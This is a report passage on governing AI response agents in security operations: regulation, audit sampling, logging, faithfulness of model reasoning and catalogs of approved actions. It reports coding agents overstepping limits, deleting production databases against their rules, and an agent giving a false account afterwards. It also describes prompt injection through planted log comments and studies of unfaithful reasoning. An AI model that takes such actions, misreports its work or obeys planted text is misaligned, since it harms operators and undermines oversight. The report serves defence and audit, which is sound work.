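The staffing rule prevents a company from replacing its night shift with an agent and leaving nobody on call, but it doesn't require the person on call to approve what the agent does. PCI DSS also requires the incident response plan to include specific containment activities for different types of incident. As with DORA, the company must know its possible actions in advance but may choose among them when an incident happens.

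### Industrial systems

Isolating the wrong controller in a factory or waterworks can stop a physical process, whereas isolating the wrong laptop might interrupt one person's work for an afternoon. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's bad recommendation could disconnect a sensor, trip a relay or stop a controller. According to them, NIST SP 800-82r3, a guide to securing industrial systems, limits automated containment to actions that operators have vetted, and IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial automation, contains the same principle. They don't cite specific clauses, so a plant operator can't tell from the paper how strict the limit is. Neither document is a law, but a contract or a regulator can make it binding.

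Under IEC 62443-3-3, a more concrete part of the series, security measures must not interfere with the essential functions of a high-availability control system unless a risk assessment supports it, and accounts used for those functions must not be locked out, even temporarily. These requirements apply to an action regardless of who or what chooses it. A playbook step that disables the account logged in on a workstation would break the lockout rule if the account belonged to a turbine operator, and so would an agent that took the same action.

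The vetted-action principle limits which actions an agent may take but doesn't fix their order. A plant that follows it could still, for example, let an agent choose among three vetted actions and decide the order in which to run them.

### Whether the EU AI Act reaches response agents

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically, and Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them. Tines, which sells orchestration, says in its article on AI in the SOC that these duties took effect on August 2, 2026, and that security teams therefore need traceable reasoning. It also says that regulation is about to make orchestration mandatory.

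The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties from August 2, 2026. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

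Most response agents probably aren't high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, doesn't include cybersecurity. The entry that seems closest covers "safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*) excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but regulators and courts use them to interpret the articles.

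The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) adopt the same exclusion. One excluded example is an AI honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers, which identifies and neutralizes threats in real time. The exclusion therefore covers software that acts on threats as well as software that only monitors them. The Commission also limits this high-risk category to systems that directly protect infrastructure against physical harm, and to operators that an EU country has formally identified as critical. The agent on the finance workstation meets neither condition.

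These are draft guidelines from May 2026, and the European Commission says their examples are neither exhaustive nor final. The word "solely" also leaves some cases hard to classify. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page for companies, places cybersecurity monitoring of an electricity grid outside the high-risk category. But the system in that example only alerts staff and runs separately from the systems that control the physical grid. An agent with permission to disconnect those control systems could do much more harm.

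The amended Act defines a safety component as one that fulfills a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. A lawyer could argue that an agent able to cut off a substation's controller meets the second half of the definition, and the agent's vendor would cite Recital 55 in response. The recital seems the stronger argument if the product only does security work, but it's weaker if the product looks for failing equipment as well as attackers, because the European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load or shutdown.

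Annex III also lists AI intended to monitor and evaluate the behavior of workers. A tool that scores employees on how likely they are to steal data could therefore qualify as high-risk, even if a security team runs it. The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks within a listed use, but the European Commission notes that this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. There is a much stronger case for keeping an agent outside the high-risk category if it investigates one alert about one account than if it keeps a running risk score for every employee.

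A third route to high-risk classification is through products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as the one on radio equipment. The product's safety law must also require it to have an outside conformity assessment. The law blog post *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) reports that the Commission's separate draft guidance on such products says AI used for cybersecurity may be in scope. This could matter to a manufacturer that builds an agent into a network device, but matters much less to a SOC that subscribes to an agent as a software service.

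Even a high-risk agent would not have to be deterministic. Article 12 covers event logging, which is less than the traceable reasoning that Tines describes. Under Article 14, people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and must be aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. For most high-risk systems, they don't have to approve every action beforehand. Article 15 comes closest to requiring repeatability, but it calls for consistent accuracy and robustness, which an agent could achieve while querying logs in a different order each time.

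An agent already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. Vendors often replace their models, so the exemption may not last long. Organizations that use AI, including SOCs, must take measures to help their staff understand it, whatever its risk class, though under the European Union's amendment they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Training the engineers who approve an agent's containment requests would be an obvious way to comply.

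### Official guidance on agents

Cybersecurity agencies have written more specifically about AI agents than legislators have, but their advice isn't binding. DORA permits a bank to automate isolation and doesn't rule out using an agent for it, while joint guidance from six agencies, led by ASD's ACSC, advises against using agents for anything sensitive.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by CISA, ASD's ACSC and partner agencies, advises operators of industrial systems to keep people involved in decisions and not to rely on language models for safety decisions. NIST has not yet published a final agent-specific checklist for auditors.

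### How auditors test a control

An auditor checks whether a control would work as designed and whether it did work during the period under review. When people carry out the control, the second check requires a sample. For example, a manager who approves new accounts may review some requests carefully and approve others without reading them, so the auditor examines the evidence for a selection of approvals.

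Automated controls need much less testing. If code blocks every payment above a limit unless a second person approves it, the auditor can read the rule, try a payment on each side of the limit, and expect the same result for later payments. AS 2201, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing US companies' controls over financial reporting, also allows benchmarking, in which an auditor tests a fully automated control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor can rely on that test without repeating it if the control hasn't changed and the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. The auditor has to establish a new baseline from time to time.

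A containment playbook will rarely matter to a company's financial statements, but the same reasoning suits it well. An auditor could run the finance playbook once for each outcome, keep the results, and check next year that nobody has edited it. AS 2201 also includes a caution that an automated control may depend on data outside its own code, such as the table of rates behind an interest calculation. The playbook also depends on outside data, namely its list of attackers' addresses and its inventory of machines. If the inventory lists a server as a workstation, the playbook will isolate the server even though nobody has edited the playbook.

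Benchmarking isn't easy to apply to an agent. An auditor can read the rule behind a payment limit, so a test on one payment stands for all payments on the same side of the limit. A language model has no comparable rule to read, so a correct decision about one server is weak evidence about the next. This is true even if the company freezes the model version, the prompt and the tools, and makes identical inputs produce identical outputs. If the supplier hosts the model, the company may also have trouble proving that nothing changed.

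The auditor is then back to sampling, with the same arithmetic as for tests before deployment. To be 95% confident that the agent wrongly isolates a machine in fewer than 1% of cases, the auditor needs n clean cases, where

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07.

To conclude with 95% confidence that a control fails less than 1% of the time, an auditor needs 299 cases without a failure, or 473 cases if one fails. Audit samples are often much smaller. A common sample size for a control that people operate many times a day is 25, and if all 25 cases are clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 11%.

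A 1% failure rate may not be good enough. At that rate, a SOC that isolates two machines a day would wrongly isolate around seven a year. It would also need about five months to accumulate 299 cases. If it replaced the model every three months and restarted the count, it would never exceed about 180 cases. Even with no failures, 180 cases would only support an upper limit of 1.7% on the failure rate.

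The calculation assumes the cases are independent. Suppose the 299 isolations came from 30 attacks, with about ten machines in each, and the agent handled every machine in an attack the same way. The auditor would then have only about 30 independent cases, and the limit would rise to 9.5%. Such correlation is likely in a SOC because one phishing campaign can produce dozens of nearly identical alerts in a morning.

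The sample also has to represent the cases the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. A sample of only laptops gives no assurance about servers. If a SOC isolates ten servers a year, it would take about 30 years to collect 299 server cases, and by then the model and the servers would have been replaced.

Replaying closed incidents can produce a larger sample in one night, but it can show only how the current version of the agent handles those incidents. To confirm that the agent operated properly in production during the audit period, the auditor needs records of what it did at the time. The replayed incidents must also differ from one another, because running one incident 299 times measures only repeatability for that incident.

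A company can reduce the problem by asking the auditor to rely on a different control. If ordinary code blocks any server isolation that a person hasn't approved, that code is an automated control with a visible rule, and the auditor can benchmark it as easily as a payment limit, however much the agent's behavior varies. The auditor can also use a script to compare every recorded action with the standing authorization, including its limits and expiry date, instead of checking a sample.

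Neither technique can establish whether the agent was right to isolate a particular workstation that it had permission to isolate. A reviewer has to read the evidence in a sample of cases and judge whether it justified the action, and the quality of the agent's records limits how useful that review can be.

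## Explaining a containment decision after the incident

A reviewer judging a containment decision needs to know what the system did, what information it had at the time, and why it chose that action. Suppose that in the finance incident the agent chose response B. It isolated the workstation, left the administrator account adm-07 enabled and paged the on-call administrator, who slept through the page. By morning the attacker had used adm-07 to create three more accounts, and the security manager has to explain why adm-07 stayed enabled all night.

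If the playbook had run instead, its log would show that the address was on the attacker list, that the inventory listed the machine as a workstation, and that the branch for workstations ran. Those entries are enough to answer all three questions. The branch fully explains the action because anyone can read one line of the code and confirm that the playbook would have paged an engineer if the inventory had listed a server. The only thing missing is the author's reason for writing the branch that way.

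A good agent log can show what the agent did and what text it had read. The log's only explanation of why the agent acted is the model's own statement, perhaps "commands on DC-01 are consistent with routine maintenance", and investigators have no line of code to check it against. Microsoft says in a post about AI incidents that responders can trace an ordinary software fault along a known code path, patch it and confirm the fix, but that an investigation of an AI fault may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect.

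### What the log has to contain

Several publications from 2026, among them *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and *Clawed and Dangerous*, list what an agent's log should include. *Clawed and Dangerous* also gives a sample entry for a single tool call. The table combines the publications' main items with a few that matter for containment.

| What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
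|---|---|
| Evidence as the model read it, including the full result of every lookup | Nobody can tell whether the agent overlooked a fact or never received it |
| Prompt, tool descriptions and settings | Investigators examine today's agent instead of the one that acted |
| Exact model version | Later tests use a different model |
| The model's raw output, and the action that the software extracted from it | A software default looks like the model's choice |
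| Each tool call with its inputs | The log shows an isolation but not which machine |
| Each rule decision, with the version of the rule | Nobody can show that the policy in force allowed the action |
| Approvals, with the time and what the approver saw | An approval based on a misleading summary looks well informed |
| The identity and permissions behind each action | The action appears under an engineer's name |

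The evidence is the easiest item to lose. A link to a SIEM query isn't enough, because the same query may return something else a week later. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends copying the model's whole input just before the software sends it, since that is the only moment when all of it exists in one place. A SOC that is short of storage can prioritize retrieved documents and memory entries, which differ between runs and are hard to reconstruct. The model's supplier may not have a copy. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default is to keep API data for 30 days, and no copy is kept for customers with a zero-retention contract.

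The model's raw output matters because the software around the model can also affect the final action. Hydari and Iqbal list parsing rules, retries, timeouts and fallback paths as a source of variation separate from the model. In Khatchadourian's financial experiment, some "quarantine" decisions may have been the software's default. An investigator who saw only the final action might wrongly attribute such a decision to the model.

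*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log rejected plans too, along with how retrieved information influenced decisions. Software can easily record which documents it retrieved, but someone has to determine their influence by experiment because it isn't an event that software can log.

A log this complete is also a liability, since it holds employees' emails, file names and login histories in one place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls such a log a high-value target, but Microsoft warns that privacy settings that minimize logging leave investigators with less evidence. tianpan.co's *The Incident Ticket With No Repro Steps* suggests deleting the records after 30 days, a window it expects to cover the overwhelming majority of incidents. That may be long enough for customer service errors, but it's too short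 for a SOC because some intrusions come to light only months after they begin.

A reviewer then has to read the agent's transcript. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes agent transcripts that run to hundreds of pages, and one AI research evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens, which is roughly ten million words or 650 hours of reading. An incident on one workstation would produce far less, but a SOC with hundreds of cases a week would still want a language model to summarize the transcripts. Pilditch and colleagues caution that using a model this way gives reviewers a lot of freedom in how they analyze a transcript, which makes the analysis harder to reproduce and audit. Their software links every label that a model assigns to the passage behind it, so that a person can check the label.

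### Protecting the record

An attacker who takes over an agent has good reason to erase the evidence. Darinor proposes letting only the software around the model write to the log, using an identity that can add entries but can't read, change or delete them. The log should also sit in a system that none of the agent's tools can reach.

The organization itself may not want a regulator to see that its agent shut down the wrong server, and Emirdag (2026) points out that a company can alter any log it controls. Similarly, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) write in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that records that agents keep themselves may be useful but can't prove anything to a third party on their own.

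A common technical protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing one character of the text changes the hash completely. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format in which each record includes the hash of the record before it. If somebody edits record 3 to change "DC-01" to "FIN-22", its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 4.

The editor could then recalculate the hash in record 4 and in every later record to make the chain consistent again. The protection therefore depends on someone else holding a recent hash. Sharif's format allows for this with timestamps from an outside authority, but they are optional. Kühlewind and Birkholz include a transparency log, a ledger that makes it hard to deny later that a record existed.

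Sharif also distinguishes records written before an action from records written after it. An entry written after the isolation can document the isolation but can't prove that anyone checked the rules first. The draft therefore requires the software to record a refusal, or a decision to refer the matter to a person, before anything else happens.

A genuine record can still mislead investigators. TechInformed describes a scenario from the six agencies' guidance on agents in which someone with few privileges manipulates a trusted agent into acting for them. The log looks legitimate because the agent took the action under its own identity. In the finance incident, the attacker could have typed a comment about scheduled maintenance among the commands on the domain controller, hoping an agent would read it. Investigators would find the comment only if the log included the text the agent read.

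To protect privacy, Sharif's draft log format stores a hash of the agent's input instead of the input itself, and even the hash is optional. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy of the input is genuine, but nobody can turn it back into the text. Investigators could therefore have a log that follows the draft exactly and still be unable to find out what the agent had seen.

### Logging standards in 2026

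There is no finished standard for agent logs yet. The closest to a common vocabulary is from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives software makers shared names for what they record. According to TrueFoundry, its terms for AI agents cover creating an agent, invoking it, planning, and executing a tool. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development", and names change between versions. Greptime (2026) notes that one release renamed the field for the model's supplier, and that as of May there was no public date for a stable version.

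A bigger problem for investigators is that these conventions leave out the text of prompts and responses by default because it is often sensitive, as OpenObserve explains. A SOC that used standard tracing with its default settings might learn that its agent called the model twelve times, but not what text the model received.

Formal standards are moving slowly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes common requirements for recording events in all kinds of AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that this standard had reached its final draft and that a European counterpart had gone out for comment. The European catalog entry for an earlier draft of the ISO/IEC standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives June 2027 as the publication date.

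Sharif's proposal and Kühlewind and Birkholz's are drafts that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts expire after six months and have no official standing. Sharif's is more concrete and requires twelve fields in each record, including the agent's version, the action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. The language model's name is optional, so a record can comply without identifying the model that made the decision. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for recording the conversation itself.

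The most useful idea for containment comes from Kühlewind and Birkholz, who propose that the user's software, the agent and the services it calls each keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier. In a SOC, the EDR server would make its own record that it isolated FIN-22 at 2:14. If the agent's log showed a different machine, investigators would know that one of the two records was wrong.

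The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have also issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which includes collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence among its ten practices. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

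The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. Actions that result from an attacker's planted text count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition. The finance case would qualify only if the agent had followed its own misjudgment rather than the attacker's comment, and nobody could determine that without the text the agent had read.

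### Replaying the record and rerunning the model

Investigators can replay a complete record or rerun the model on it. A replay steps through the saved model outputs and tool results in order, without calling the model. It reconstructs the incident identically every time, even after the supplier has retired the model. A rerun gives the model the saved inputs and lets it choose again. This tests what the agent tends to do in that situation, which may differ from what it did during the incident. Khatchadourian's "controlled replay" is a rerun in this sense, because the model generates new output from frozen data.

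*The Incident Ticket With No Repro Steps* illustrates the confusion between the two with a support agent that closed a customer's account when it should have given the customer a 30-day grace period. An engineer sends the same message through the agent twice more, and both times it does the right thing. It would be natural to conclude that the problem has gone away. But if an agent makes an error in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n reruns is

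1 − 0.98^n,

which is 4% for two reruns and only 18% for ten. By the same arithmetic as for audit samples, a 95% chance takes 149 reruns. Even that many don't measure a rare error well, because one error in 149 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 3.7%.

These numbers are less discouraging than they look, because a rerun doesn't have to repeat the whole investigation. The SOC can load everything the agent had read just before it decided to leave adm-07 enabled, and ask the model for the next step 149 times. Each rerun takes one model call and no live tools, so it doesn't matter if the agent requests a lookup that nobody saved. If the real mistake came earlier, for example if the agent never checked which other accounts the attacker had used, the reruns have to start before that point.

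Tianpan.co recommends reporting the result as a rate, such as nine out of ten, instead of "could not reproduce". Rates also let investigators test causes. Suppose the agent leaves adm-07 enabled in 16 of 20 reruns. The team then deletes only the comment about scheduled maintenance from the saved input, and the agent leaves adm-07 enabled in just 4 of 20. The comment clearly affected the choice, whatever explanation the model generated. Smaller differences take far more reruns to detect. A team would need about 2,300 reruns of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fix reduced an error rate from 2% to 1%.

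Sometimes there is no further reason to find. If the model chooses response A in half the reruns and response B in the other half, from exactly the same input, then the evidence favored neither and a random draw decided between them. That is a true explanation of why adm-07 stayed open, though a security manager will find it uncomfortable to present to the board.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

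Reading the model's reasoning would take much less effort than running hundreds of tests, if the reasoning were reliable. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. According to a prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), an explanation can fail by including something that isn't part of the true reasoning or by leaving out something that was important to the answer. Omissions are more dangerous in incident response, because the missing item could be the attacker's comment.

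Researchers can test for omissions in a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. When the hint changes the model's choice, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Chen and others in which reasoning models, which are trained by trial and error to work through problems in writing, acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

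Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one step at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps changed the answer when removed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, the share was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions. Turning on a reasoning mode does not guarantee a high score, since Grok-4 scored lower on judging the sentiment of a text with its reasoning mode on than with it off.

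A low score on this test doesn't prove that the reasoning is false. Removing one step from a person's explanation of why a film review is positive wouldn't change the answer either, because the answer is obvious without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether the model follows them, and finds that the role of the reasoning depends on how hard the task is. This is mildly encouraging for incident response, because an agent that must combine six lookups to trace a stolen account probably relies on its written steps more than a model judging a film review does.

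Reasoning models seem to explain their decisions more faithfully than ordinary models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three of them substantially more faithful, though the study tested only hints that suggested what the user believed. The paper also cites evidence that a model's private reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it displays. According to Darinor, several suppliers never reveal this private reasoning, so a SOC may be unable to keep it. The stated reason in the SOC's log may therefore be less faithful than the reasoning it couldn't record.

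Some researchers think these results make reasoning look worse than it is. In the title of a 2025 post from the AI evaluator METR, cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Von Arx, Deng and others argue that reasoning "may be highly informative" despite being unfaithful. This is a sensible position for an investigator, who can learn a lot from an incomplete account.

The most practical test for a SOC, from *Position* (2026), is to change the factors the model gave as decisive and check whether its behavior changes as its reasoning implies. If the agent left adm-07 enabled because the commands looked like routine maintenance, then replacing them with an attacker's commands should make it disable the account. If it still leaves the account enabled, the stated reason doesn't fully explain the decision. Comparing the stated reason with the log takes even less work and should come first,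 since it can show without a rerun that the reason is false, as when the agent cites commands it never looked up.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, arithmetic and similar exercises, on models that now have newer versions. None of it measures an agent choosing whom to lock out of a network. It's enough to show that a stated reason isn't proof, but a SOC can't use it to estimate how often its own agent's reasons are wrong.

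### What a human analyst could have explained

Human analysts set a modest standard for explaining containment decisions. People often give sincere reasons for choices that something else influenced, and an analyst working at three in the morning may write only "isolated host, escalated". In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI's false "safe" label missed far more malicious emails than those who didn't, but probably not all of them would have named the label as their reason.

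An agent's log is a better record of what happened than an analyst's. It can include every line the agent read, in order, while an analyst's log shows at most which pages were open on the screen. Investigators can also rerun an agent many times from the same starting point, which they can't do with an analyst.

An analyst can answer questions about things that aren't in the log, such as a maintenance window the administrator mentioned at lunch. An analyst also gives evidence knowing that they can be disciplined or retrained. Questioning an agent afterwards only makes a model generate more text. Still, a SOC that replaces an analyst's judgment with an agent probably gains more in explanation than it loses, provided it keeps the full record.

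### The deletion at PocketOS

Detailed public accounts of a response agent causing damage are hard to find. The closest cases involve coding agents, which also have permission to act on production systems. One of the best known happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses.

PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes* describes how a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit an obstacle while working on a task in staging, a test copy of a company's systems. The agent chose to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, using an access token that someone had created for managing domain names. Railway didn't ask for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and the deletion also destroyed all the backups stored with it.

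Pignati reports in *The 9-Second Post-Mortem* that the deletion took a single request, and that the founder, Jer Crane, had to reconstruct bookings from payment logs and email confirmations. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

It is therefore clear what the agent did, down to the request and the token, and part of what it had seen. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless a user explicitly asked for them.

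The reason for the deletion is much less certain. Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. He called the reply a "written confession", according to aiengsimplified. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes the line "I violated every principle I was given". The confession is weak evidence of the reason, because the model generated it after the deletion, in reply to a question from the person whose data it had deleted. A model given the rules and the outcome could write the same text whether the agent had disregarded the rules, lost track of them, or misidentified the volume as part of staging.

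An earlier case shows that such statements can be wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin, and afterwards attributed this to "panicking". It also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

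Notes from before or during an action are better evidence. In a third case, described in Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, investigators first examined the database's own system tables, a record independent of the agent that shows whether someone has dropped tables or only emptied them. They then found the exact command in the transcript of the agent's session, along with notes showing that the agent had treated the operation as read-only. The notes don't show why the model misjudged the command, but they make deliberate rule-breaking a much less likely explanation.

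Wisp traced the root cause to production credentials that the agent had picked up from a stray file on a developer's machine. Fortune (2026) reports a similar finding from another incident, in which Claude Code destroyed a website's database. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real. In both cases, investigators found a fixable problem without establishing why the model acted as it did.

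Accounts of the PocketOS deletion agree on what happened but not on why. The OECD's summary attributes it to a misunderstood task, Chandler to an agent that ignored its instructions, and Pignati to infrastructure that trusted an agent "working exactly as designed". Rerunning the model from the saved session, with and without the rule against destructive commands, could help decide between these explanations. A token that worked only for domain names would have stopped the deletion in all three cases, so PocketOS didn't need to settle the cause before restricting the token.

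## Restricting the agent to a catalog of approved actions

An action catalog is a closed list of the types of containment action that an agent may request. Ordinary code rejects anything else, so the restriction works whatever the agent's reasons are. A token limited to domain names works the same way, because the hosting company's software refuses every other request.

The limit has to be in code or permissions, not in the prompt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent allowed to run a program can still use a destructive option it has been told to avoid. It recommends limiting permission to make changes to one named capability and one bounded target, for a limited time. It also warns that an agent that can't delete a saved copy of a system directly may still be able to do so indirectly. A catalog therefore does little to restrict a SOC's agent if the agent also has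 a general administrator password.

### From an intent to a command

Koutidis and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Clone Systems, built a response system around a catalog of six actions, called "intents". The model can request blocking an internet address, killing a process, quarantining a file, deleting a file, disabling a user, or running a custom script from a template on the central server. It supplies the arguments, such as the address or process number, but never writes a command.

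A request to block an address goes through these steps:

1. A small program on each machine sends security events to the central server, which groups related events into an incident.
2. The model reads the incident and a redacted excerpt of the log, then requests "block IP" with an address.
3. Code on the server confirms that "block IP" is in the catalog.
4. The code checks that the argument has the exact form of an internet address. A host name or a sentence fails.
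5. The code inserts the address into a command template for the machine's operating system. Linux, Windows and macOS each have their own.
6. A scan rejects the finished command if it calls a program outside a short permitted list or contains characters that could start a second command.
7. The small program on the machine runs the command, and the server stores the command, the model's rationale and the result.

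Attackers can write some of the text in the logs, so a separate filter screens what the model reads. In a test, the filter caught 189 of 200 hostile inputs, while the model alone recognized 50. The filter also raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. An input that gets past it can still influence which intent and argument the model picks, but can't add its own command, because the model's output never becomes a command.

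The choice of entries also determines which responses are possible. In the finance incident, an agent with this catalog could block the attacker's address and disable adm-07, but the catalog has no entry for isolating a workstation or ending a session. Unless somebody had prepared a custom script, response A would be unavailable, and the attacker might return to the open session through another address. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their catalog favors containment, and that repairs such as patching would need more entries or a person's approval.

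### Two failures in a live exercise

The researchers staged three attacks on a test system and recorded what the model requested.

| Attack | Alerts | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 to block an address | Correct action and target |
| Remote control of a machine through a command shell | 14 | 1 to kill a process | Correct action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 to block an address | Should have disabled the account |

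The model handled one of the three attacks correctly. That is a fairer summary than saying 36 of 41 requests were right, because all 36 concerned one address in that attack.

In the second attack, the model took its target from a field in the alert's metadata instead of the process number in the log. Koutidis and colleagues report that the argument check would have rejected this value because it had the wrong form. This was somewhat lucky, because if the model had copied the number of another running process, the argument would have passed the check and the command would have killed the wrong program.

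In the third attack, the model asked to block the attacker's address, the most prominent item in the log, instead of disabling the stolen account. The researchers count this failure as contained because blocking an address is on the approved list. The block would have done little damage, but it would have left the stolen account enabled. An engineer at an approval gate might well accept the request, since blocking an attacker's address is reasonable and nothing on the screen would show that a more important step was missing.

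All 41 requests required manual approval, and the system dispatched none of them. The exercise therefore provides evidence about the requests the model generates, but not about how the commands behave on real machines.

A second list that maps objectives to the actions that serve them can partly remedy drifting intent. *CyberLLM* (2026), a response system for vehicles, has a fixed map like this. Code rejects any action that doesn't match the declared objective, and a separate model can veto further actions but can't permit any that the map forbids. If the objective in the third attack had been "stop use of the stolen account", such a map could have rejected all four requests. The SOC would then have had no response until the model tried again or a person stepped in. The map also doesn't help if the model declares the wrong objective.

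### What a catalog restores

With a catalog, a change board again knows every type of action that can occur. The board can predict less than it could with a playbook, but much more than it could from an agent's prompt and a promise to contain threats.

A catalog also makes the commands testable. Five fixed intents on three operating systems need about 15 templates, or a few more if different versions of Linux need their own. An engineer can run them all on test machines in a day or two. Because only the argument changes between runs, the test results are good evidence of how the next run will behave, as they are for a playbook step.

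Engineers can also write an action's reversal in advance. Wazuh's *Active response*, documentation for the open-source security platform whose design Clone Systems follows, describes a timeout after which the software runs a "reverse command". An engineer can test a block and its reversal together before any incident. Killing a process and deleting a file can't truly be reversed, so their catalog entries should state this and probably require approval.

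In *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026), the agent instead writes a rollback script for each action it proposes. The script goes into the analyst's ticket, ready to run with one click. This covers actions with no prepared reversal, but the script may get its first real test during an outage that the agent has just caused. The researchers measured data loading, alert speed, detection accuracy and total response time, but didn't test whether the scripts worked.

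It isn't always obvious which actions are reversible. Vallabhaneni and colleagues classify cutting off a live session as reversible and disconnecting a host as irreversible. Zeltser's test leads to roughly the opposite classification, because an agent can fully undo only the disconnection. With a catalog, the organization at least has to decide this once for each action, before an incident.

A catalog makes logs uniform because every request has the same fields. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) also sorts every run into one of six outcomes, including a valid block, a decision not to act, a malformed report and an action outside the catalog. An engineer then knows to check the prompt or the parser after a malformed report, and the evidence after a decision not to act.

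### What a catalog leaves open

PocketAgents also shows how much freedom an agent keeps even when its catalog has only one action. The agent can only block a network endpoint, which is one port (a numbered channel) at one address. PocketAgents tested three models in 18 trials of the same simulated ransomware attack. Half the trials used an agent that looked for the attacker's control server, and half used one that looked for stolen data leaving the network.

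| Model | Blocked | Malformed report | Decided not to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The catalog couldn't determine whether the agent would act. When searching for the control server, GPT-4o-mini blocked it in two trials and declined to block it in the third. The 13 trials with a block ended with one infected machine and no stolen files, while the other five ended with seven infected machines and four stolen files.

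Strict checks contributed to those losses. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight report objects during its failed trial but left the report out of its final answer, so the code did nothing. Barbieri and colleagues defend ignoring earlier reports because an agent may have revised its conclusions since writing them. They're probably right, but a SOC that adopts this rule needs to page somebody when a report fails, because the attack continues. GPT-5.2's perfect score suggests that malformed reports may be less of a problem with current models. Every trial included an attack, so the results don't measure how often these agents would block something harmless during ordinary operations.

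The catalog also doesn't fix the target of an action. In PocketAgents, software also checks each target against the records the agent retrieved, but only after the trial. All 13 blocks passed, and all hit the attacker's endpoint. This kind of check is good at catching machine names that the model invented, but it wouldn't protect the domain controller in the finance incident, because DC-01 appears throughout the evidence about adm-07. The wrong target in Clone Systems' exercise came from the alert itself, so it might also have passed.

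A catalog of approved actions also doesn't set the order in which they run. The plans in the SOCpilot study used only actions from their catalog and still broke rules. Palo Alto Networks' *Key components and concepts*, the documentation for its agent product, defines a plan as actions that run "in parallel or sequentially". If an agent ends a session and disables the account in parallel, the order depends on which system responds first, and the attacker may be able to log back in if the session ends before the account is disabled.

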